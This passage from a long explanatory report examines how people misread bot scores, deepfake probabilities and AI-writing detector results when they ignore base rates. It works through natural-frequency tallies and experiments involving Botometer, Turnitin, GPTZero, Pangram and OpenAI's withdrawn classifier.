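where B stands for a bot, H for a human, and P(B) for the base rate. The left side is the likelihood ratio. It has to exceed 1 if the base rate is 50%, about 5.7 if it is 15%, and 19 if it is 5%. So a researcher needs the base rate to choose the best cut-off, but the base rate is what the researcher wants to find out.

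There is a way out of the circle if somebody has measured the error rates on similar accounts. The share of accounts flagged, q, includes both right and wrong flags, and one can solve for the base rate:

$$P(B) = \frac{q - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

Suppose Musk's lawyers flagged 33% of accounts with a cut-off that caught 80% of bots. If the cut-off also flagged 10% of humans, the base rate of bots would be (33 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 33%. If it flagged 30% of humans, the base rate would be (33 − 30) / (80 − 30), or 6%, which is close to Twitter's figure. Both false-positive rates are realistic, since Gallwitz and Kreil found in 2019 that Botometer, at a cut-off of 0.5, flagged 10.5% of NASA-related accounts and 35.9% of the staff of a German news agency.

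Musk's lawyers and Twitter were also counting different things. The data stream that the lawyers used shows only accounts that tweet, according to the Texas broadcaster KVIA. It therefore leaves out bots that only follow others and people who only read, though those people can be among Twitter's daily users. Some bots, such as automated weather services, aren't spam, and people can post spam by hand. In principle, 33% of visible accounts could be automated while fewer than 5% of daily users were false or spam. In his own filing, Musk described the analysis as "constrained" by limited data. He completed the purchase in October 2022, before the case came to trial.

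### The end of live scores

Public use of Botometer peaked in January 2023, at 79,621 checks by Elmas's count. Twitter then restricted access to the data the tool needed, and checks fell from about 520 a day in June to none by early July. The tool returned in 2024, but only as an archive.

An archived score describes an account as it was before the summer of 2023, and the 15% estimate is several years older. Since then, the platform, now called X, has begun to share advertising revenue with accounts that attract engagement, and language models have made convincing bots much cheaper to run. Elmas mentions both as reasons to expect more automated accounts. Someone who looks up an old score today would therefore need a new base rate, and would need to check whether the same person or program still runs the account.

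## Experiments in which people were shown a classifier's output

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives natural frequencies to people reading bot scores, AI-text flags or deepfake scores. Some researchers have recommended them for similar purposes. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018), which covers how analysts read the rules produced by some machine-learning programs, advises showing natural frequencies alongside percentages. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022), a study of students on a machine-learning course, calls counts a known remedy and suggests putting them in a table like the one for Schnell's 10,000 essays. Both base this advice on the older experiments with word problems.

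In existing experiments, researchers showed people a classifier's flag, score or diagnosis and measured how they interpreted it. Few of these experiments varied the base rate.

### Radiologists and a cancer detector

The experiment closest to a direct test used a computer-aided detection (CAD) program that looks for cancer in mammograms. Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, recruited 28 radiologists at two conferences in Chicago. On each of 20 trials, a screen showed how common breast cancer was in a group of patients, the program's sensitivity and false-positive rate, and whether the program had flagged a mammogram. Without seeing the mammogram, the radiologists used a slider to estimate the chance that it showed cancer.

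This experiment showed participants the base rate and varied it between 0.5% and 5%. The false-positive rate ranged from 5% to 95%, and the sensitivity was 95% or 100%. At a sensitivity of 95%, the correct answers after a flag are as follows.

| False-positive rate | Base rate of 0.5% | Base rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 50% |
| 25% | 2% | 17% |
| 50% | 1% | 9% |
| 75% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 5% |

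The radiologists' estimates were 30 percentage points too high on average, and were too high even when a program with 100% sensitivity had found nothing, which rules cancer out. The flag and the false-positive rate both had a significant effect on the estimates, but the base rate didn't. Branch and colleagues conclude that the radiologists gave the base rate too little weight.

The experiment was not very good at detecting this kind of neglect, however. In three of the table's five rows, the two correct answers differ by only about 8 points or less, so even a perfect reader would barely have moved the slider when the base rate changed. The large overestimates are more informative. When Branch and colleagues tested base-rate neglect and the inverse fallacy in a statistical model, neither fully explained the errors.

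Each figure appeared on the screen both as a decimal, such as 0.005, and as a count, such as "5 in 1000". Branch and colleagues call these counts natural frequencies, but they apparently don't meet Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's definition, because the count for the false-positive rate covered only healthy women. Every radiologist saw both formats, so the experiment can't show whether the counts helped. It does show that adding counts to the decimals isn't enough to prevent large errors, even among radiologists.

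Branch and Hegdé (2023), in *Toward a more nuanced understanding of probability estimation biases*, gave similar tasks to 23 people with no special training. Some estimated the chance of cancer after a program's decision. Others judged whether a driver was drunk from a breathalyzer result, or whether an enemy sniper was present from a drone's report. The screen again showed the base rate and gave every rate as both a decimal and a count. The factors they measured, such as the base rate and the false-positive rate, together accounted for 30% to 45% of the variation in the answers, and no single factor accounted for much more than half of that. They argue against blaming the errors on any one cause, including base-rate neglect. If they are right, adding only the missing base rate to a detector report may still leave many readers with the wrong answer.

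### Judging Twitter accounts without help

In *Duped by Bots*, Kenny and colleagues (2022) tested how well people identify bots without a bot score before testing whether a score helps. They showed 50 Twitter profiles to 113 Americans recruited online, who decided whether each profile belonged to a human or a bot. Each profile included details such as a picture, description, follower count and recent tweet.

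Kenny and colleagues analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they choose one answer. The theory calls the first of these "sensitivity", but it doesn't mean the share of bots that a person catches, so it is clearer to use its symbol, d′. The second is the response criterion, c. The usual formulas are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

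H is the share of bots that a person calls bots, and F is the share of humans that the person calls bots. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. A person who is guessing has a d′ of 0. A positive c means the person leans towards answering "human", and a negative c means they lean towards "bot".

Here are two imaginary people with the same d′ and opposite criteria, each judging 1,000 accounts.

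| | Cautious person | Suspicious person |
|---|---|---|
| Bots called "bot" | 60% | 80% |
| Humans called "bot" | 20% | 40% |
| d′ | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| c | 0.29 | −0.29 |
| Mistakes if 50% are bots | 300 | 300 |
| Mistakes if 15% are bots | 230 | 370 |

The two people make the same number of mistakes when there are equal numbers of bots and humans, but at Botometer's base rate of 15% bots, the suspicious person makes far more because there are many more humans to mistake for bots.

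Participants had a modest d′ and clearly leaned towards answering "human". Kenny and colleagues used a regression instead of the simple formulas so that they could relate the answers to other variables. They estimated a 76% chance of answering "human" when everything else was average, even though half of the profiles were probably bots and the instructions had warned participants to watch for them. People who reported more experience with social media were worse at telling bots from humans. Participants were also more inclined to call an account a bot when its politics differed from their own.

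Kenny and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lean towards "human". People may think it worse to call a human a bot than to miss a bot. (The abstract states this preference backwards.) Or they may believe that most accounts are human, in the study and perhaps in the world. In that case, they would be using a base rate from Twitter in an experiment where it didn't apply. The experiment can't separate the two reasons, because the share of bots never changed.

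### A bot score, a warning and a video

Kenny and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Social Bot Detection Through Aid And Training*, tested three kinds of help using 60 Twitter profiles. In the first experiment, one group saw a "bot indicator score", another received a warning about social bots, and a control group had no help. The second experiment compared the score, a training video on how to spot bots, and no help.

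The score improved people's judgments and reduced their overconfidence in both experiments. The video also helped, but somewhat less, and the warning had no effect. Unlike the score and the video, a warning gives people no new way to tell bots from humans. In signal detection terms, it might be expected only to shift the criterion, so that people answer "bot" more often. Participants rarely wanted to share posts from an account they had labelled as a bot, even when they agreed with the post, so wrongly labelling a human as a bot would have reduced that person's audience.

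These are the best experiments on bot scores, but Kenny and colleagues had no independent record of who ran each account. To decide which accounts were bots, they estimated the probability that each one was a bot from the agreement of three machine-learning algorithms. In the earlier study they had used two, Botometer and Bot-hunter, and called the resulting estimate the "bot indicator score". The score that participants saw in the later experiments was therefore probably the same estimate that determined the right answers.

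If it was, a participant could do very well by copying the score. The improvement then shows that people noticed the score and were willing to follow it, but not that they got better at finding real bots. If all three algorithms mistook an enthusiastic human for a bot, a participant who correctly disagreed would have been marked wrong. Gallwitz and Kreil inspected flagged accounts by hand and found that Botometer did make such mistakes.

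For the same reason, these experiments can't test base-rate neglect. An account with a score of 80% counted as 80% likely to be a bot, so taking the score literally was correct. On Twitter, with a base rate of 15%, a score of 0.80 calibrated on equal numbers of bots and humans means about a 41% chance that the account is a bot. The experiments compared kinds of help, not base rates, and participants who learned to trust the number could have been badly wrong outside the experiments.

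Some outside evidence supports the algorithms' scores. About a year after scoring the accounts in the earlier study, Kenny and colleagues looked them up again. Twitter had suspended 7 of the 13 with scores above 75% and none of those with scores below 25%. Suspension doesn't prove that an account was automated, but it doesn't depend on the two programs.

In the two experiments in *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, participants judged 20 Twitter profiles, half of them bot-like, without seeing a classifier's score. The selection of profiles started from Botometer scores, but two researchers also labelled the profiles by hand, taking particular care over those with scores near the middle. An experiment that combined hand-checked labels like these with a displayed score could show whether people know when to overrule the detector.

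### Advice that favours a rare disease

Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, studied what happens when people who may neglect base rates get advice from a classifier that overstates how common something is. Their 46 participants, all living in Britain, read lists of symptoms and decided whether each imaginary patient had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever. They then saw an AI program's diagnosis and could change their answer. The ten symptoms don't separate the three diseases well, which made the base rates important.

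Participants worked through 60 cases with each of two programs. One program had been trained on equal numbers of patients with colds and dengue, and the other on data in which about 90% of the patients had dengue. Participants didn't know the makeup of either training set, but they knew roughly how common the diseases are in Europe. Von Felten and colleagues had described the cold as the "most prevalent human disease" and dengue as "very rare", with six cases caught locally. They used words rather than numbers to spare participants any calculation. The researchers kept these base rates the same throughout and varied only the training data.

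The table shows the odds that a participant chose dengue over a cold, calculated from the study's regression estimates. Odds of 0.63 mean 63 dengue answers for every 100 cold answers.

| Program's training data | Before the advice | After the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of each disease | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Mostly dengue | 0.70 | 1.10 |

People chose dengue less often after seeing the first program's advice and more often after seeing the second's. With the second program's advice, they chose dengue, a very rare disease, slightly more often than the cold. As the cases went on, people working with this dengue-heavy program also chose dengue more often before seeing its advice, while people working with the first program chose it less. Von Felten and colleagues conclude that the program's bias and people's own bias reinforced each other.

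Von Felten and colleagues also conclude that participants showed little base-rate neglect about dengue at the start, because they chose it less often than a cold. That seems generous, since most people catch at least one cold a year and dengue should almost never have been the answer when the symptoms fit all three diseases. Participants evidently gave the base rate some weight, but far too little. They chose influenza about as often as a cold, which the researchers do count as neglect.

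However, participants who followed the European base rates would not have scored well. The researchers drew the cases from a simulated group with equal numbers of patients with each disease, so dengue was often the right answer. Someone who noticed that many symptom lists looked like dengue might reasonably have started to doubt the base rates in the instructions.

When participants' first answer was wrong and the dengue-heavy program's advice was right, they switched to the right answer only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the other program. The researchers made both programs wrong in half of the cases, so the difference came from the kind of mistakes, not the number. Participants seem to have noticed that one program kept giving "dengue" as its answer and discounted its advice, but their own answers still shifted toward dengue.

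Something similar could happen with AI-text detectors. An instructor who sees a detector flag essay after essay may come to believe that AI-written essays are common in the course, even if most of the flags are wrong, and then become more suspicious of essays the detector hasn't checked. This inference rests on data from 46 people diagnosing imaginary patients. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that grids of icons could help users see the base rates and the imbalance in the training data, but they didn't test this.

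### A probability or a category

Some detectors give a probability and others just a label. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), a preprint from November, reports an experiment that compared the two as teaching aids. The 300 participants, all novices, judged how likely a white blood cell in a picture was to be a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 pictures and learned the right answer after each one. Next they practised with a classifier that was right 94% of the time, and saw its output after giving their own answer. Finally they judged new pictures without the classifier or feedback.

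One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were closer to 50% than its accuracy warranted. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which matched its accuracy and were often close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only the category, blast or not. The researchers told all participants that half of the cells would be blasts, so participants knew the base rate, which stayed the same.

At first, participants were far too confident. Almost half of their answers were at most 10% or at least 90%, although only about 70% of all answers were on the right side of 50%. By the end, only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities was better calibrated. Its calibration error, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of blasts, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the error in the other two groups hardly changed. In the study's model, when people in this group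 said 90%, the cell was a blast about two thirds of the time at the start and a little over three quarters of the time at the end.

All three groups also became about 3 or 4 percentage points more accurate, with no clear difference between them. So the people who had seen cautious probabilities mainly learned to be less extreme, and those who had seen well-calibrated probabilities learned no more than those who had seen only the category. The researchers' explanation is that a very accurate, well-calibrated program nearly always gives probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so its output is much like a label.

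The result suggests that replacing a label with a calibrated probability won't by itself make people more careful. It doesn't mean that a detector should show scores that are too cautious, because the researchers measured what people could do once the classifier was gone, whereas an instructor with a flagged essay has to interpret the score on the screen. The base rate was also always 50%, so the participants never had to work out what the same probability would mean where blasts are rare.

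### Deepfake scores

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses data from an experiment that Groh and colleagues published in 2022, and describes the procedure. Participants watched a video and moved a slider between "100% confidence this is not a deepfake" and "100% confidence this is a deepfake". They then saw a classifier's probability and could move the slider again before giving their final answer. Half of the 54 videos were deepfakes, so this experiment didn't vary the base rate either.

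*Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) reports that the experiment's 304 paid participants averaged 66% accuracy. It criticizes the experiment for having no group that worked without the model. Each participant's first answer provides a rough comparison, but by the second or third video participants had already seen the model's earlier answers and could have learned from them.

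The model's performance figures show why its probabilities were hard to use. *Beyond AI advice* gives its accuracy as 78%. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which uses the same data, gives the area under its ROC curve as 0.95. If both figures are for the same videos, the model was very good at ranking deepfakes above real videos but put a fair number of videos on the wrong side of 50%. A viewer who used 50% as the cutoff would then have made more mistakes than one who used a better cutoff. Early Botometer users had the same difficulty with raw scores, which were better at ranking accounts than at estimating the probability that an account was a bot.

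Without help, people tend to mistake fakes for real videos, much as Kenny's participants mistook bots for humans. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports 780 judgments of videos with sound, 390 of deepfakes and 390 of real videos. People correctly identified deepfakes 282 times and wrongly called real videos fake 82 times. They were right 76% of the time overall and were as confident about the deepfakes as about the real videos, although they made more mistakes on the deepfakes.

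On a site where deepfakes are rare, people with the same error rates would be wrong far more often when they called a video fake. If they watched 10,000 videos, 100 of them deepfakes, they would call about 72 of the deepfakes and about 2,080 of the 9,900 real videos fake. Only 3% of the videos they called fake would be deepfakes, compared with 77% in the experiment.

Newer research often avoids showing people the score. People judge first, the classifier judges separately, and software combines the two judgments. *Beyond AI advice* argues that combining independent judgments this way improves accuracy. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026), a study of crowds judging deepfakes, cites earlier evidence that groups of people informed by a machine can do better than either people or detectors alone.

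*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people and AI detectors identify bots that learn to avoid detection. For five days, participants used an experimental social network with 305 accounts, 80 of which were bots, and reported the accounts they suspected without learning whether they were right. Combining their reports with the detectors' predictions worked better than using either alone. Only 86 of the 225 recruits took an active part, and the base rate was fixed at 26%.

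When software combines the judgments, nobody has to interpret the score, which removes one source of error. A base rate is still necessary, because a rule for combining reports and scores that works when a quarter of accounts are bots may flag too many humans as bots when 1% are.

### Whether feedback helps

People might learn what a score means if they found out each time whether it was right. The evidence on such feedback is mixed, and it concerns people's own ability to recognize AI text. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), participants read 16 self-descriptions, half of them written by a language model. Those who were told after every answer whether they were right did no better than the others. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts, or at least learn when they can't* (2025) reports more promising evidence for feedback. Experience alone didn't help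 in that study, where people who often used language models were no better at recognizing AI text than people who seldom did.

Feedback may also leave confidence unchanged. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), people judged deepfakes twice and received corrections, and they were more confident than their accuracy justified. They rated their confidence only once for each set of videos, at the end, so the study can't show whether the corrections changed it. In the cell-image experiment, participants still gave very extreme answers during the phase in which they got feedback on all 100 pictures, and its authors cite earlier research in which this kind of feedback did not improve calibration.

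In *Mental Models and Learning* (2024), the economists Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel tested whether feedback reduces base-rate neglect. They gave people a standard problem, stating a base rate and the reliability of a signal, and let them answer it many times while seeing the outcomes. Many continued to neglect the base rate. Esponda and colleagues argue that people who start with a wrong idea of the problem feel sure of their answer and so pay little attention to evidence against it. The problem was abstract and did not involve a detector, but an instructor who is certain that "98% AI" means a 98% chance that the text is AI-written could ignore contrary cases for the same reason.

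People can also learn the wrong base rate from feedback. A training course that uses equal numbers of AI-written and human essays may help instructors recognize AI text, but its corrections can also lead them to believe that half of all essays are AI-written. They are unlikely to correct that impression in their own classes, because they usually learn whether an essay was AI-written only if it was flagged and the student then confesses or proves the detector wrong.

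## AI-writing flags in the classroom

OpenAI released a free detector for AI-written text on January 31, 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. In *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the company reported that the detector labelled 26% of AI-written texts "likely AI-written", but also 9% of human-written ones. It withdrew the detector that July because of its "low rate of accuracy". OpenAI's published figures are still enough to work out what a flag would have meant to a teacher.

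Suppose that 200 of 1,000 essays are AI-written. The detector flags 52 of those 200 and 72 of the 800 human-written essays. So 52 of the 124 flagged essays (42%) are AI-written, and an essay labelled "likely AI-written" is more likely to be human-written.

Tarran (2023) published similar tallies in *OpenAI's text classifier won't calm fears about AI-written homework*, on a Royal Statistical Society website. Each row below describes 1,000 pieces of homework.

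| Assumed base rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 | 86 | 13% |
| 17% | 44 | 75 | 37% |
| 30% | 78 | 63 | 55% |

The 5% and the 17% come from the same poll of Stanford students. Of the respondents, 17% had used ChatGPT for final assignments or exams, but only about 5% had submitted its text with little or no editing. The share of flags that are right is therefore 13% if only the latter counts as AI-written, and 37% if edited AI text counts too. The 37% is probably too high, because it was calculated with the same detection rate for edited and unedited text, and OpenAI warned that editing could defeat the detector.

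OpenAI measured the 26% and the 9% on what it called a "challenge set" of English texts. The area under the detector's ROC curve was 0.66 on that set and 0.97 on another set of test texts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases AI text detector for ChatGPT and other models*. OpenAI had not tested the detector on student essays, so its error rates in a classroom could have been lower or higher than those used in these tallies.

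### Words instead of numbers

OpenAI's detector calculated a score between 0 and 1, but the website showed users one of five phrases instead. The Decoder lists the range of scores behind each phrase and the share of human and AI texts that received it. The following counts apply those shares to 1,000 essays, 200 of them AI-written.

| Label | Score | AI-written essays | Human-written essays | Share that is AI-written |
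|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | below 0.1 | 4 | 40 | 9% |
| Unlikely | 0.1 to 0.45 | 20 | 120 | 14% |
| Unclear | 0.45 to 0.9 | 68 | 400 | 15% |
| Possibly | 0.9 to 0.98 | 56 | 168 | 25% |
| Likely | above 0.98 | 52 | 72 | 42% |

The phrases were less misleading than the scores would have been. A teacher who saw "99%" would probably have felt certain, although only 42% of the essays with scores above 0.98 are AI-written in this example. "Likely" is a weaker claim than "99%" but still too strong, since most people take it to mean more likely than not. With these error rates, an essay labelled "likely" is more likely than not to be AI-written only if more than about 26% of all the essays are.

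The other phrases don't match the evidence very well either. "Unlikely" and "unclear" sound different, but they change the odds by almost the same amount. "Possibly" raises the chance that an essay is AI-written from 20% to only 25%, although a suspicious teacher might see it as confirmation.

All five of OpenAI's phrases describe how likely it is that AI wrote the text, but OpenAI could not know this without the base rate of AI-written work in each teacher's class. A phrase such as "more typical of AI text than of human text" would have described only the evidence.

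### A share, a confidence or a category

Teachers now mostly see percentages again, and their meaning varies by product. Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already used, added an AI detector in April 2023. Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report* defines the percentage as the amount of "qualifying text" that the detector identifies as likely AI-generated. Only prose sentences in longer pieces of writing qualify. If half of a lab report is tables and lists, a score of 40% means that the detector flagged 40% of the other half.

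Turnitin hides scores between 1% and 19%. The instructor sees "*%" and no highlighted passages, because the company found that false positives are more common in this range. Turnitin had earlier added only an asterisk next to the number, a change that THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) attributes to feedback from educators. Reports from before July 8, 2024 may still show the number.

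In practice, the rule works as a cut-off at 20%. Hiding the number prevents anyone from mistaking a score of 12% for a 12% chance of cheating. But the asterisk looks different from the 0% that Turnitin shows when it finds nothing, so an instructor may suspect that the company is withholding evidence against the student.

GPTZero, another widely used detector, assigns the whole text to one of three classes: AI, Mixed or Human. In a help page updated in October 2026, GPTZero explains that the percentage is the model's confidence in that class. "100% AI" means high confidence that AI wrote the whole document, and "100% Mixed" means high confidence that both a person and an AI contributed.

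GPTZero has pointed out that an "AI probability of 50%" could mean either that the detector is unsure or that half of the text is AI-generated. Separating the class from the percentage should make this clearer, but the company still warns users, in *How to Understand Your AI Scan Results*, that "6% AI" does not mean that 6% of the document is AI-written.

GPTZero also labels its confidence in each result and gives an error rate for each label: less than 2% for "highly confident", around 10% for "moderately confident", and 14% or more for "uncertain". It tells users to treat an "uncertain" result as no clear signal. The model generally favours a "human" result when it isn't confident that a text is AI-written.

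If the "less than 2%" error rate came from a collection with equal numbers of human and AI texts, it would not hold in a class where AI-written essays are rare. The instructor could still misread it as the chance that a highly confident result in that class is wrong.

The meaning of a score can also change when another company passes it on. K16 Solutions, which supplies software to schools, includes GPTZero's results in its own reports. In *AI Detection Submission Results*, Gough tells the firm's customers that a score of 95% means a high probability that "AI was used". GPTZero's 95% AI score refers to the whole document being AI-written, which is a much stronger claim.

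Pangram's percentage, like Turnitin's, is a share of the document. Pangram wrote in March 2026 that scores below 20% often reflect ordinary writing aids and that scores above 60% often call for a conversation with the writer. If a course bans AI, Pangram considers even 15% probably worth investigating, whereas Turnitin would hide a 15% score. Both policies could be sensible if Pangram's low scores are more reliable than Turnitin's, but an instructor who switches from one product to the other can't keep the same cut-off.

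Software that queries Pangram directly receives several numbers at once. Pangram's *Inference API* shows a sample result that labels a document "Mixed" and classifies 70% of it as AI-generated, 20% as AI-assisted and 10% as human. One passage has an "AI assistance score" of 0.85 and "High" confidence. In version 3.3 of the detector, released in May 2026, that score determined the passage's category. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) lists scores up to 0.25 as human, scores of at least 0.75 as AI, and those in between as lightly or moderately AI-assisted.

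Pangram 4 replaced this version in July 2026. Utomo (2026), in *Pangram 4*, explains its results using the company's technical description, in which the score for a passage is

$$P(\text{AI-generated}) + 0.5 \times P(\text{AI-assisted})$$

A score of 0.5 can therefore come from a confident classification of the passage as human-written and AI-edited, or from an even split between fully human and fully AI-generated. Pangram states that the score is not the probability that the passage's label is right, and that its "High", "Medium" and "Low" confidence levels are "not a calibrated probability estimate".

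Pangram 4 labels a whole document "Human" if at least 90% of its characters are human-written, "AI" if at least 80% are AI-generated, and "Mixed" otherwise. Utomo, who works with such detectors professionally, reports these cut-offs correctly but then writes that an 85% AI-generated document would be labelled "Mixed", when it would be labelled "AI".

The table compares the three products on a hypothetical 1,000-word essay in which the student wrote 700 words and copied 300 from a chatbot. It shows what each detector would display if it made no mistakes, and what an instructor would conclude by reading the percentage as the chance of cheating.

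| Detector | What the percentage measures | Result for this essay | Mistaken conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnitin | Share of the prose | 30% | Probably innocent |
| GPTZero | Confidence in the class | Mixed, close to 100% | Almost certainly guilty |
| Pangram | Share of the text | 30% AI, "Mixed" | Probably innocent |

All three results are correct, but none of them is the chance that the student cheated. The student cheated if the course forbids using a chatbot's text, and did nothing wrong if the course allows it, whether the screen shows 30% or 100%.

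An instructor also has to decide whether "Mixed" counts as a flag. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), researchers ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both detectors had very low false-positive rates when only the label "AI" counted as a flag. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "Mixed" labels and less confident results, and Pangram's was much higher when they included "Mixed" labels. So an instructor who investigates every "Mixed" essay can't rely on the error rate for the label "AI".

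Turnitin's highlighted sentences raise a similar problem. Chechitelli, the company's chief product officer, gives a false-positive rate of around 4% for sentences. *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences* explains this as a 4% likelihood that "a specific sentence highlighted" by the detector is human-written. That describes the false discovery proportion, not the false-positive rate, and Botometer's makers made the same mistake in their tutorial. If 500 of 10,000 sentences are AI-written, a false-positive rate of 4% means that the detector highlights 380 of the 9,500 human-written ones. Even if it also highlights all 500 AI-written sentences, 43% of the highlighted sentences are human-written.

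### Vanderbilt's 750 papers

In August 2023, Vanderbilt University announced that it was turning off Turnitin's AI detector and explained why in *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023). Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022. The university reasoned that, at Turnitin's claimed false-positive rate of 1%, the detector could have wrongly labelled around 750 of them as partly AI-written if it had existed then.

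The count makes a small percentage easier to picture, but it is only one of the four counts in a full natural-frequency tally. To work out what share of the flags would have been wrong, readers also need the number of papers that the detector would have flagged correctly. The next table adds that number for three base rates, assuming that the detector catches 85% of AI-written papers.

| Base rate among 75,000 papers | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
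|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 750 | 0% |
| 2% | 1,275 | 735 | 63% |
| 10% | 6,375 | 675 | 90% |

The number of wrong flags hardly changes, but the share of flags that are right rises from none to nine in ten. Someone who hears only about the 750 may conclude that most flags are wrong, and someone who hears only about the 1% may conclude that 99% of flags are right.

Vanderbilt's choice of 2022 also matters. ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year, so people wrote nearly all of the year's papers, and nearly all of the flags would have been wrong. That had changed by the spring of 2023. THE Journal reports that Turnitin's detector processed 38.5 million submissions in its first six weeks and rated just under a tenth of them as at least 20% AI-written. At that rate, it would have flagged up to 7,500 of 75,000 papers. If 750 of those flags were wrong, about one flag in ten would be false.

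This estimate assumes that Turnitin's 1% is accurate and that Vanderbilt's students were like Turnitin's other users. Even so, it shows that the same number of papers, 750, could make up nearly all of the flags in one year and a tenth of them in the next.

A university can decide that 750 wrongly flagged papers are too many without knowing what share of flags are correct. It might reasonably reject a detector whose flags are correct nine times out of ten if the tenth student has to go through a misconduct hearing. But an instructor with one flagged paper needs to know that share, which can't be calculated from the 750 alone.

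Vanderbilt University also had reasons that didn't depend on this calculation. Turnitin had switched the detector on with less than a day's notice, at first offered no way to switch it off, and didn't explain how it identified AI writing. The university mentioned evidence that detectors more often flag non-native English speakers, and it worried about the privacy of student work if instructors turned to other companies' detectors.

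### What teachers do with a flag

Mike Perkins and colleagues tested how university staff deal with AI-written papers in *Detection of GPT-4 generated text in higher education*, published in the *Journal of Academic Ethics* in 2024. *New Research*, an issue of the academic misconduct newsletter The Cheat Sheet, describes the experiment. The researchers had GPT-4 answer real questions from business courses, using prompts designed to evade detection, and mixed the resulting 22 papers with real students' work. They asked markers, who knew that some papers might be AI-written, to report any suspicious paper through the university's usual misconduct process.

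Turnitin flagged 20 of the 22 AI-written papers (91%), and markers reported 12 of the 22 (54.5%). The 54.5% is the share of all the AI-written papers, but the Cheat Sheet treats it as the share of flagged papers that went to a formal inquiry. Markers reported between 10 and 12 of the 20 flagged papers, or 50% to 60%, depending on whether they also reported the two that Turnitin missed.

So the markers left at least eight correctly flagged papers unreported. They may have distrusted the flags, or believed them but thought a formal report needed more evidence. The counts don't show which reason applied.

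The experiment doesn't support the newsletter's other argument, that false positives rarely ruin students' lives because so many flags never lead to an inquiry. All 22 papers were AI-written, so the results can't show how often markers report an honest student whose paper Turnitin has wrongly flagged. The university's procedure is a better reason for reassurance. A central office investigates each report, and the case goes through several panels and discussions with the student before anyone imposes a penalty.

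In the same experiment, Turnitin identified on average only about 55% of the text in these papers as AI-generated, although GPT-4 had written all of it. This result is easy to confuse with the separate figure of 54.5%. An instructor who read 55% as the chance of cheating would have thought cheating only slightly more likely than not, and one who read it as the exact share of AI-generated text would have concluded that the student had written almost half of the paper.

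Online posts about detectors give some idea of how people experience accusations. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (Gaba and De Cristofaro, 2026) analysed 3,789 Reddit posts from December 2022 to December 2024. Posts about detectors expressed negative emotions more often than other posts, by 13 percentage points overall and 19 points in student communities. Only 204 of the posts came from student communities, and people with a grievance are probably more likely to post. The study therefore shows that detectors upset people, but it does not measure how often instructors misread them or accuse innocent students.

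Some universities advise against using detectors. The teaching centre at the University of Kentucky, in guidance from 2026, does not recommend them for assessing students, and the university has no licence for one. One of the centre's reasons is automation bias, the tendency to treat a machine's output as more accurate or objective than it is. It warns that users may take a result as definitive even if they know the detector's limitations. If that is right, explaining the base rate to instructors won't always prevent this. The centre adds that detectors probably won't flag every student's work, so some students face heavy scrutiny that others escape.

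### Wrong beliefs and wrong procedures

An instructor can misunderstand a flag and still treat the student fairly. Someone who thinks "98% AI" means a 98% chance of cheating may ask to see drafts, find them convincing and drop the matter. Another instructor may know that only 42% of the flags are right and fail every flagged student anyway. Natural frequencies could correct the first instructor's misunderstanding, but they wouldn't help the second instructor's students, because that instructor already knows how often the flags are wrong.

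Detector makers' advice is mostly about procedure. When OpenAI released its detector, Jan Leike, the head of its alignment team, said that the tool would sometimes be wrong and that people shouldn't rely on it alone (Fortune, 2023). Turnitin and GPTZero still advise against punishing a student based only on a detector result. In *How should I review the AI Writing report?*, Turnitin calls the score "a single data point" for the instructor to weigh. The University of Kansas, in *Why you should use caution with AI detectors*, tells its staff that the detector "provides information, not an indictment".

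An instructor can follow all of this advice and still mistake the score for the chance that the student cheated. Very little other evidence, perhaps just an unusually polished paragraph, might then be enough to make the instructor feel sure. The instructor would in effect be deciding the case on the flag, even though it was not officially the only evidence.

A fair procedure also needs a threshold of certainty. Tarran compares two legal standards. Civil courts generally require a probability above 50%, while surveys of judges put "beyond reasonable doubt" between 80% and 99%. For an essay flagged by OpenAI's detector to have an 80% probability of being AI-written, at least 58% of all the essays checked would have to be AI-written. For a 90% probability, that share would have to be 76%.

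Even then, the base rate would describe the class, not the individual student. The statistician Robert Matthews told Tarran that using it to judge one person is like convicting someone for living in an area known for criminal gangs. Matthews would start from the chance that this student used ChatGPT for this assignment. That is the right starting point, but an instructor usually has to estimate that chance from impressions and can easily count the same evidence twice. If an instructor suspects a student because an essay sounds formulaic, and the detector then flags it for the same formulaic phrasing, the flag adds much less evidence than its likelihood ratio suggests.

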